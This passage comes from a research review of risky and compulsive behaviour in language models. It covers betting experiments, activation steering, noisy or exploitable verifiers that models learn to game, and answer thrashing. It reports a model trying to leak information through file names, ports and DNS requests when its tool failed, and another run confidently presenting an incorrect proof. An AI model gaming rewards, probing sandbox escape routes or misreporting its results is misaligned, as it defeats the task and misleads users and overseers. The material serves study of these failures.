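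The betting rule that produced the most bankruptcies also had the smallest average bet. LLaMA went bankrupt more by continuing to play than by raising its bets, although Lee and colleagues locate loss chasing in the choice of bet after a loss. Being able to lower its bet may have helped LLaMA keep playing, since a model that must bet $37 every time can't cover three losses in a row. Letting LLaMA lower its bet but never raise it would show how much the bankruptcies depend on escalation.

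Choosing the bet also had a weaker effect in the investment game, where it mainly made games longer. Bankruptcy depended more on the maximum bet. When models had to bet the maximum, raising it from $10 to $70 increased the bankruptcy rate from 5.8% to 46.5%.

### Setting a target

In the investment game, telling models to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The increase was 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 27 for GPT-4.1-mini, 21 for Claude and 16 for Gemini, but only 4 for LLaMA and 0.3 for Gemma. Telling models to maximise their reward made no difference to the bankruptcy rate.

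Models often moved their targets, which could otherwise have served as stopping rules. The moving-target rate was 11–17% without the goal instruction and 48–50% with it. The rate without the instruction is uncertain because the count included phrases such as "reach $100" that may not have expressed a goal. When only explicit goals were counted, the rate was about zero without the instruction and 25–37% with it. This difference is partly a result of the setup, since a model has to state a target before it can raise one.

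Playing until a target is reached is dangerous in a game with losing odds, because the expected balance can never rise. If a model starts with $100 and plays until it either reaches $200 or goes broke, its chance of reaching $200 is at most 50%. If it then raises the target to $500, its chance of getting there from $200 is at most 40%, so its chance of turning the original $100 into $500 is at most 20%. In one game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its money to $200 and then set a new target of at least $500, to provide "a substantial buffer for future rounds".

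A target above the current balance also gives a losing model a reason to keep playing. In another game, Claude was down to $66 and wrote that it wanted to reach at least $100 and needed to gain $34.

### Which gambles the models preferred

Without the goal instruction, the models mostly chose the least variable gamble. If the randomness of a reward itself attracted them, they should have favoured the 10% chance of a ninefold payout, which lost the same amount on average. Claude chose it 1.6% of the time, Gemma 0.9% and LLaMA 20.5%. The figures for the two GPT models are unreliable because many of their replies were cut off before the final decision, but in the complete replies to the basic prompt they chose it 5.5% of the time.

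Gemini was the exception to the preference for low variance, which resembles the risk aversion of many simple learners. It chose the most variable gamble 88% of the time without a goal and 93% of the time with one.

The goal instruction raised the pooled share of the most variable gamble from 26–32% to 38–42%, and Gemma was the only model that did not follow the trend. This need not reflect a preference for risk, because the most variable gamble is a reasonable choice once a model has adopted a high target. A winning $10 bet gains $80 on the most variable gamble and $8 on the least variable one, so a model trying to turn $100 into $180 needs one win instead of at least ten. Every dollar bet loses 10 cents on average, so making fewer bets also reduces the expected loss.

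These results concern the variance that models chose. Neither game tested whether variance keeps a model playing, which would require the experimenter to assign it. Researchers could give one group of models a machine with a 10% chance of a ninefold payout and another group a machine with a 50% chance of a 1.8-fold payout, keep the bet the same, and compare how many rounds each group played. A third group could play a machine that always returned 90 cents for every dollar. If models kept playing that machine too, randomness would have little to do with their losses.

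### Instructions and limits that reduced the losses

Telling models the odds helped only a little. Among prompts with three additions, the bankruptcy rate was 27.7% when two of them stated the payout and the chance of winning, and 35.9% otherwise. Overall, models that chose their bets went bankrupt more often when the prompt stated these odds, but those prompts also contained more additions in total. Bankruptcy rose with the number of additions, from 11.5% with none to 59.0% with all five across four models.

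Lee and colleagues had better results when they told models explicitly that the game had negative expected value and that stopping immediately would maximise expected value. When models could choose bets of up to $70, this reduced the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to 0% for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without this information.

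Another test included a worked example of either cautious or escalating play in the prompt. If the models mainly copy patterns in the prompt, the escalating example should have led to many more bankruptcies. It clearly did so only for Gemini when it chose its own bets, with a bankruptcy rate of 52% after the escalating example and 21% after the cautious one. When LLaMA chose its own bets, it went bankrupt in about 82% of games after either example. The test could not remove the influence of training data, so the models may still draw on writing about gamblers.

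Du (2025), in *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce chasing through training. Du defines loss chasing in a language model as giving riskier answers after an error, where risk combines factual risk, controversy and uncertainty. The training method penalises wrong answers 2.25 times as heavily as usual, a ratio from research on human loss aversion, and teaches the model to estimate probabilities accurately. When the model answers, a separate mechanism also lowers the risk it may take:

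risk tolerance = base tolerance × (1 − β × recent error rate)

If β is 0.5 and the recent error rate is 40%, the tolerance falls by 20%, and the system discards candidate answers above the new limit.

Du reports a loss-chasing rate of 0.089 for the resulting 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.187 for GPT-4 and 0.243 for LLaMA 2-70B. The reduction relative to GPT-4 is 52.4%, but the abstract gives 24.3%. For overconfidence, the abstract gives a reduction of 18.7% and the results section gives 33.3%. These inconsistencies make the size of the benefit hard to trust. The mechanism also directly limits the behaviour that the test measures, and the test used question answering, so it is unclear whether the method would make a model leave a slot machine.

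Limits set outside the model don't depend on its judgment. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, fixing the bet or lowering the maximum bet reduced bankruptcy without any change to the model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a record of six months of trading by language models, offers some support from real markets. It found that a two-line rule for closing positions beat every policy that left the exit to discretion.

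### Reading and changing the wager from inside

The researchers then looked for signs of risky betting in Gemma's and LLaMA's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. After removing the influence of the balance and the round number, they tested whether a simple linear model could predict each betting index from 200 of these features in games not used to train it.

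The predictions were weak but better than chance. For the slot machine, they explained about 17% of the variation in betting aggression for Gemma and 11% for LLaMA. For loss chasing, the figures were 6% and 11%. Adding the activations to the visible record of the game raised the explained variation in Gemma's betting aggression from 14% to 20%. But a predictor trained on the slot machine failed on a roulette-style game with the same average loss, so a monitor of this kind would have to be rebuilt for each task.

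To test whether the activations control the bet or only correlate with it, Lee and colleagues sorted rounds by bet size, adjusted for balance and round number. They subtracted the average activations in the most cautious quarter of rounds from those in the boldest quarter to get a direction in the model's activation space. They added this direction to six consecutive layers of the network while the model decided.

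Adding more of the direction led to larger bets, and the increase was greater than with random directions of the same size. Removing the direction lowered Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. On Gemma, adding the direction had a stronger effect after losses than after wins, and the goal instruction strengthened the effect further.

Adding the direction from the sparse-feature predictor of betting aggression did not change the bet. When the researchers fitted a predictor of the same quantity to Gemma's raw activations, adding its direction did raise bets, although they did not compare that run with random directions. The failure may therefore come from the sparse features, so it does not establish that predicting and controlling risk are separate inside the model.

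Researchers can use the successful direction to increase or decrease betting. It provides little evidence about compulsion, because they built it from the difference between large and small bets, and it would presumably exist in any model that varies its bet sizes.

### How much depends on the prompt

The five prompt additions come from research on human gambling, and they strongly affected the results. With a $70 maximum and all five additions in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in 40% of the games in which it chose its bets, and GPT-4.1-mini in 56%. With the basic prompt, two of the three models in that experiment never went bankrupt at any maximum, whether or not they chose their bets. An agent that handles money for a business may never be given a hint about hidden patterns, but it could easily be told to set its own target.

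The basic prompt also omits the odds. Three losses in a row at an unfamiliar machine don't establish that the game is unfavourable, since such a streak is fairly common even on a machine that pays well. Some early play could therefore be a sensible way to learn the odds. That explanation is weaker for a model that has played 28 rounds, and it doesn't apply when the prompt states both the payout and the chance of winning.

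The experiment with the expected-value instruction also included games without it. Among those games, LLaMA placed a bet in only 56 of its 100 fixed-bet games, and Gemma in only 21. Part of the gap between fixed and chosen bets therefore came from whether the models began to play, not from how they reacted to losing.

### Evidence from newer models

All six models were small or already old by 2026, and no known published study has repeated the slot-machine experiment on that year's frontier models. The closest follow-up, *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), instead had GPT-4.1 make repeated gambling decisions under assigned personas.

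Newer models turn down bad bets much more reliably. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure option. When the gamble had the lower expected value, GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in the slot-machine study, took it 54% of the time. The figure was 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 9% for Grok 4.3, 6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 3% for GPT-5.2.

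Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found a similar trend, with later GPT models closer to risk neutrality. They gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15, and estimated the sure amount that each model treated as equivalent to the gamble. On their scale, a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its answers depended more on wording and context.

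A model that reliably maximises expected value would leave Lee and colleagues' slot machine at once if given the odds. But a model's single choices may not predict its behaviour over many rounds. GPT-4.1-mini scored 10.02 in Mikaelson and colleagues' test, only slightly above neutral, but went bankrupt in 56% of its slot-machine games under the most elaborate prompt.

Repeated betting by stronger models gives a mixed picture. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, had five models bet on a full season of English football, with real odds and five runs each. The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to bet for the fastest long-run growth:

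share = (b × p − (1 − p)) / b

where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit per dollar bet if the bet wins. For Lee and colleagues' slot machine, p is 0.3 and b is 2, so the result is −0.05. A negative share means that the player should bet nothing.

Every model lost money on average. The average losses ranged from 8% of funds for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, with Claude Opus 4.6 losing 11%. Six of the 25 runs ended with no money. The models lost mainly because they predicted matches less accurately than the bookmakers, and many also sized their bets badly. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for sizing bets by the Kelly criterion but never managed to use it, and one of its runs ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining money.

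Some runs of the two strongest models reduced their bets after losses instead of chasing them. One Claude Opus 4.6 run cut its bets from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses. One GPT-5.4 run concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for the rest of the season, which was as close as it could come to stopping because the rules required at least one bet on every matchday. Other runs persisted with a failing method. Runs that never adapted lost 70% on average, compared with 11% for those that adapted fully.

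Poker gives similar evidence about how models react to having less money. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most played more cautiously when they started with fewer chips than the other players. However, the experimenters had assigned the smaller stack, so those models were not trying to win back money they had just lost.

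## Training language models on wrong or random rewards

Unlike the betting experiments, training changes a model's weights. Researchers can deliberately make the rewards wrong or random and compare the resulting models, so these experiments can establish causes more firmly than observations such as the answer loops seen in Anthropic's models. However, they mostly measure accuracy and do not include extinction tests.

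### How a verifier's errors weaken the reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common training method. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a verifier marks each one 1 or 0. The algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average mark from the answer's mark and dividing by the standard deviation of the marks. Answers with positive scores become more likely, and those with negative scores become less likely. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer scores +1.73 and each failing answer −0.58.

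Verifiers sometimes reject right answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a set of software tests may miss a bug. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

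Two rates describe these errors. The false positive rate, ρ⁺, is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the false negative rate, ρ⁻, is the probability that it rejects a right one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong answer earns ρ⁺. The gap between them is

J = (1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺ = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. If ρ⁺ is 0.1 and ρ⁻ is 0.3, right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so J, the difference, is 0.6. When half the model's answers are right, the average reward is 0.4, and right answers average 0.3 above that. With a perfect verifier they would be 0.5 above the average, so errors reduce the advantage to 60%, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

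If ρ⁺ is 0.6 and ρ⁻ is 0.5, right answers earn 0.5 and wrong ones earn 0.6. J is then −0.1, so training makes wrong answers more likely.

J depends only on average marks. A verifier that marks each answer 0 or 1 by flipping a fair coin gives rewards with the largest variance possible for such marks, but its J is zero because every answer gets the same mark on average.

### Slower learning or the wrong lesson

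Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how these errors should affect a whole training run. They assumed that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, the simplest version of their result is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, accuracy has no tendency to change. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes learning slow when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and a model that never gives a right answer can't start to learn at all.

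On this account, noise with a positive J delays learning but does not change the final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their equation implies a longer delay in removing the last few errors. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.3, a model that starts with half its answers right would need about four times as long as under a perfect verifier to cut its error rate to 1%, and about twelve times as long to reach 0.1%.

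The equation also leaves out sampling noise. GRPO uses only a few answers at a time, so the probabilities vary randomly around the predicted path, and they vary less when the groups are larger. When J is zero, only this random variation remains. A model could then drift into favouring one answer by chance, although different runs would drift in different directions.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They changed the verifier's marks at random and ran each condition five times for 1,410 steps. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 test problems on its first attempt.

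| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction around J = 0, as predicted. A coin-flip reward barely changed the model's performance, but a slight bias towards wrong answers nearly destroyed its ability to solve the problems. The collapse may have reinforced itself, because a failing model may write longer answers, and the training software gave zero reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, which would lower J further.

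The noisy runs were still less accurate than the clean runs when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would eventually catch up.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that reward variance can matter when the average gap is equal. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the reward's standard deviation, σ, would be about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives. Since σ is in the denominator, the equation predicts learning more than twice as fast with only false negatives. The measured gains were 3.2 points with only false negatives and 1.8 points with only false positives. The more variable reward slowed learning and created no attachment to the rewarded behaviour.

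### How much random error a model can tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found smaller losses in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained the larger Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems and tested it on 90 others. Each problem had three tests, and the reward was the share an answer passed. In the main experiment, they selected each group of answers with a fixed probability and reversed every test result in the selected groups.

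Without noise, the average test score late in training was 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 point out of 100, reversing 25% lowered it by 1.4 points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2.0. Performance fell substantially at 40% and above. The estimates are uncertain, and at 20% noise the data are compatible with effects from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

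Reversing 20% of groups gives a J of 0.6, the same as in the first worked case. Four in five groups push the model in the right direction and the fifth pushes it in the opposite direction, which leaves a net push of 60%.

Errors that strike answers separately did more damage at the same rate. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B achieved these scores:

| What the noise reversed together | Best score | Final score |
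|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All results for a group of answers | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test, for every answer in the group | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| Each test result separately | 0.854 | 0.852 |

Separate errors can change which answers in a group score highest, and GRPO learns by comparing those scores. The last two rows are based on two runs each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

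Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

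Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the true score peaked early and then declined while the judge's marks kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run, but random errors would not be expected to produce that pattern.

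### Errors the model can learn to trigger

The verifier described earlier rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers at random, a model that repeats a wrong answer after it was accepted once will have it rejected nine times out of ten. If instead one wrong answer in ten uses a particular shortcut, and the verifier accepts all of these and no other wrong answers, ρ⁺ is still 0.1 and J is still 0.6 at the start. But the shortcut always earns 1, while right answers earn 0.7 on average.

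Training therefore makes the shortcut, which always earns the same false reward, more common. As the shortcut replaces other wrong answers, ρ⁺ rises from 0.1 towards 1 and J falls from 0.6 towards −0.3. J is an average over the answers the model currently gives, so measuring it before training can't reveal this danger.

Egashira and colleagues tested such triggers in arithmetic tasks, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. The loss of accuracy depended on how often the model used the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

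Another of their triggers worked only half the time, and the model did not learn to exploit it. This is the closest these studies come to comparing a random false reward with a steady one, and the random reward was less attractive. But halving the trigger's success rate also halved its average reward. Once honest answers succeed more than half the time, they earn more than the trigger does. To isolate the effect of randomness, the experimenters would have had to double the reward whenever the trigger worked.

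Training can favor a shortcut over right answers even when both earn the same reward. Suppose a model uses the shortcut in 10% of its answers and gives right answers in 5%, and the verifier accepts both every time. The model samples the shortcut twice as often, so training reinforces it twice as often, and the gap between them grows. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a general version of this feedback for a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer. The gap doesn't always grow, because what the model learns from right answers can also make shortcuts more or less likely.

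Accuracy falls when the shortcut's share of accepted answers grows enough to outweigh the rise in acceptance. If the verifier accepts 50% of answers and 30% of those are shortcuts, 35% of all answers are right. If acceptance rises to 80% and the shortcut's share to 60%, only 32% are right, even though the reward has risen 60%.

In small simulations, the outcome depended on what share of accepted answers were shortcuts at the start. Accuracy improved when the share was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and declined throughout when it was 50%.

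Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a right ending, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint instead of solving the problem. The researchers first trained the model on examples of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers, and then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. Afterward, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were right.

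This pursuit meets the definition of compulsive pursuit because it defeated the task, but it did not lower the model's return, which was almost perfect under the training reward. The prompts and earlier training made the shortcut easy to find, so the result shows how far exploitation can go but doesn't measure how often it happens.

Models have found such errors without a planted hint. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which a language model judged the answers. On a mathematics dataset, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another experiment, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". But a consistent error doesn't cause this kind of failure if the model can't exploit it. In one of the studies they review, faulty software tests raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out problems did not fall and the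 errors did not multiply over 800 steps.

### The dispute over random rewards

A reward that ignores the answer has a J of zero, so a model should learn nothing from it on average. In 2025, however, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Gupta and Joshi, who recount the dispute, note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

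Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of each token (a unit of text). With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move to between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.85 can fall only to 0.68, but its upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. Clipping therefore limits decreases more than increases for likely tokens. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, and this Qwen model already tended to reason in computer code, which helps it with mathematics.

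If this is right, random reward can entrench a habit without favouring any particular answer. The experiments in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) support only part of this idea. Random rewards made the model's outputs steadily less varied with clipping and more varied without it. Yet accuracy often improved in the runs without clipping, and sometimes fell in the runs with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the researchers calculated that the rest of the learning signal was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. These results suggest that clipping can narrow a model's behaviour, but it did not explain the better scores in these runs.

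The model may instead have been recalling test problems it had memorised. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the model, it reproduced none.

Wu and colleagues also found that the starting score understated the model's ability. The standard conversation format lowers this model's score before training, and much of the apparent gain only restored the score it could already reach without the format. Random reward may have helped the model adopt a suitable format and then retrieve answers it had already learned.

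The next experiment used newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about MATH-500, because the correct reward in this experiment gave partial credit for close answers, while the random reward was still 0 or 1.

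Chen and colleagues argue that memorisation can't fully explain the gains, because strong models outside the Qwen-Math family also improved. Without clipping, a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although its training broke down around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training data may also have included the test, did not make similar gains. But the Llama version's base model and teacher both show signs of having memorised MATH-500, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of model strength from that of memorisation.

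Their mathematical argument is also incomplete. It measures how much useful signal a group of answers loses when random marks replace correct ones. For a group of G answers of which n are right, the expected loss is

n(G − n)/G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so a strong model loses less. But in each case the loss equals the signal a correct verifier would have provided, so the expected remaining signal is zero. The argument helps explain why strong models are more stable under random reward, but not why they improve.

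The cause of the gains is still unsettled. Memorisation and format account for a good part of the original Qwen result, and a model's existing habits clearly affect the gains. The model cannot pursue the random reward in any of these experiments, because every answer has the same chance of earning it.

### Rewards that ignore the model's answers

A model trained on rewards unrelated to its answers might also be worse at learning later. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) reports the 16-pair experiment on control over rewards, which followed an experiment in which the models chose their own answers.

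In that first experiment, eight pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which they answered A or B twice. One copy in each pair received a reward 90% of the time after answering B and then A, and 10% of the time after any other sequence. The other copy received the same rewards at the same moments, regardless of its own answers. Each copy lost 0.2 points if it answered B first.

All the copies had learned to answer B and then A before the game began. The copies whose answers controlled the rewards did so in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, while their twins did so in only 634. In more than half of the rounds, the twins answered A twice, which avoided the penalty. The twins mostly stopped answering B and then A once their rewards no longer depended on it, even though the rewards kept coming.

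Schulz then trained every copy on a similar game with new answers and new target sequences. The copies that had been in control improved by 4.0 points more than their twins, averaged over the training period, and improved more in all eight pairs. The twins learned more slowly but reached about the same level after 16 updates. The result also held with other starting models and with a model about three times as large.

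To test whether lack of control had harmed the twins or control had helped the others, Schulz trained further copies that received no rewards in the first game. The twins later learned about as fast as these unrewarded copies (their 0.6-point lead could easily be chance), so random rewards had done little damage. The copies with control beat the unrewarded ones by 3.8 points, so control had helped.

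The copies in control had also practised different answers from their twins. The 16-pair experiment removed this difference by fixing all the answers in advance. In every batch of eight rounds, one copy's two rewards always followed the same answer sequence, while its twin's two fell on random rounds. The first copy improved 8.7 points more than its twin on the new task.

Schulz suggests that a noisy verifier might slow a model's later learning in proportion to its noise. This is still a conjecture, because the experiments used small models playing simple games and compared only rewards that followed a rule with rewards that followed none.

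### Remedies

Better verifiers help, though often by less than their accuracy would suggest. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that has a small language model recheck any answer a rule-based checker rejects. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step 6% slower. Another verifier was far more accurate than a standard checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Removing errors that the model can exploit matters more. When researchers retrained a judge to reject known tricks, the average number of false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and the runs that had previously collapsed no longer did. A new search still found phrases that got the improved judge to accept wrong answers between 9% and 31% of the time.

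If the errors are random and their rates are known, a correction can restore the average reward. It replaces each mark r with

(r − ρ⁺)/J

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.3, a mark of 1 becomes 1.5 and a mark of 0 becomes −0.17. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as under a perfect verifier. The correction also divides the noise by J, so it becomes unreliable as J approaches zero. In GRPO, the designer must apply the correction after the algorithm rescales the marks, because rescaling would otherwise cancel it. Related methods gained 1.2 to 6.7 points with real verifiers. But they assume every wrong answer is equally likely to pass, and nobody has tested them against an error the model can exploit.

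Regularisation limits how far training can move a model. A common form, the KL penalty, penalises the model for departing from a reference version of itself. Rad and colleagues calculated that accuracy then settles between its starting level and the extreme it would reach without the penalty. The penalty therefore prevents total collapse when J is negative, although accuracy still falls. It also keeps accuracy short of perfect when J is positive, so extra training can't fully make up for the noise. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, a different form of regularisation did not stop exploitation from growing.

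Regularisation can't separate right answers from wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and neither can any other method that uses only the verifier's marks. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of answer, one right and one wrong. If the right kind were wrong and the wrong kind right, the training record, including the marks, would look the same, so a method that suppressed the wrong answers in the first case would suppress the right ones in the second. Moya and colleagues proved that no method limited to the verifier's marks can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking a loss of right answers.

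They therefore added audits, which check whether some of the accepted answers are actually right. Their correction makes the errors found by the audits less probable, but removes any part of that change that would slow the growth in overall acceptance, so right answers must replace the errors. In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised the final share of right answers from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. This task was a favourable test, because the audits were always accurate and the model had only one obvious shortcut.

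Occasionally switching to a perfect verifier was less effective in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tasks. Training that had stalled recovered when they used the perfect verifier every ten steps. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

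## Observed loops and excessive persistence in frontier models

If a verifier marks the same wrong answer as right every time, a model may go on writing that answer even when its own reasoning contradicts it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case from the model's training. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.)

In an example of what Anthropic calls answer thrashing, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It worked out that −½S = −12, so the area S was 24, but then wrote 48. It noticed the mistake, worked out 24 again and wrote 48 again. As this went on, it wrote that it kept typing 48 by accident, switched to capital letters and suggested that a demon had possessed it. Finally, it derived 24 once more and put 48 in the answer box.

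The answer key for this problem gave 48 instead of the correct answer, 24, so training rewarded a wrong answer (a false positive) and did not reward the right one (a false negative). But the reward was not random, because the key presumably gave 48 every time. The model's final answer was 48, which was incorrect but matched the key.

### How far the wrong label explains it

To find the source of the 48, Anthropic used an attribution graph, which traces an output back through the network's internal features. The graph led to a feature that promotes "48" and was already active while the model was processing the problem statement. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model that puts another model's activations into words. Its output described a classic geometry problem with 48 as the standard answer.

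Both results suggest that the model had memorised 48, but they don't show how. The wrong label is the obvious candidate, and a direct test would be to correct it, repeat the training and see whether the thrashing disappears.

The attribution is weaker for other cases. The Opus 4.6 card reports that thrashing "often" occurred on problems with wrong labels, but gives no count. Anthropic corrected its earlier explanation in its later card for Claude Mythos Preview, because it had also found thrashing in other situations, such as on variable names in code. It now suggests that memorised sequences of any kind can cause the problem. *Answer Thrashing*, a web summary of that card, gives two examples. In one, the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts when its reasoning gave 405 or 810. In the other, it added "I literally cannot help myself" after repeatedly writing "UseFieldNameByDefault" when it was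 trying to write the name "UseDefaultIfEmpty".

Once a wrong word has appeared several times, the model's tendency to continue patterns in its own text may also prolong the loop.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, and that it is about 70% less frequent in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 would be about 0.03%. Anthropic did not see thrashing in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6.

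In most of the Mythos Preview episodes, the model recovered and completed its task or gave the correct answer. Occasionally it gave up and submitted an empty answer, such as an empty list, which failed the task and probably earned no reward. Only these failures clearly fit the definition of compulsive pursuit, since the model lost just some time in the episodes where it recovered.

### A tool that returned nothing

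Mythos Preview also produced a much longer loop. It had a simple question to answer, but its tool for running commands returned no output. The model made 847 attempts to get around this, including trying to pass information out through file names, network ports and DNS requests. In the end, it drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

The agent's 847 attempts included different workarounds. Trying several makes sense because a new one can succeed where the previous one failed. If the attempts had all been identical, the 1% change-detection rule applied earlier to animals would allow that many only if the agent expected the tool to work about once in 184 tries. A better measure of persistence would count repeats of the same method separately from new methods.

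Anthropic also measured the model's activations along directions that correspond to emotion concepts. These activations show how strongly the model represents a concept, but they don't establish that it feels anything. The "frustrated" measure peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed. The "desperate" measure rose gradually and then fluctuated. The "sorry" measure rose towards the end, as the model worked on its apology.

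The model was also writing about desperation at the time, as in the code comment "This is getting desperate". The activations may therefore partly reflect the text and may not have caused the persistence. An experimenter could test this by adding or removing the "desperate" direction and counting the attempts, much as Lee and colleagues did with a direction for bet size.

In another transcript, Mythos Preview was asked to prove an unprovable inequality. It soon recognised that the problem was underspecified but tried anyway. The "desperate" measure rose as attempts failed and stayed high while the model claimed to give up but kept trying. The measure fell when the model settled for a trivial version of the problem, with the free variables set to zero. The model then went over this approach 56 times and confidently presented an incorrect proof. This loop was much shorter than the one with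 the broken tool, but it ended worse because the user received a false answer instead of an apology.

Averaged over 40 episodes of answer thrashing, measures for "stubborn" and "outraged" also jumped at the first wrong word and returned to normal when the model recovered. But such signals do not reliably indicate loops. In Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a feature for panic and anxiety that was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, including many long chains of reasoning with no expressed distress.

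### Loops and unnecessary searching in agent logs

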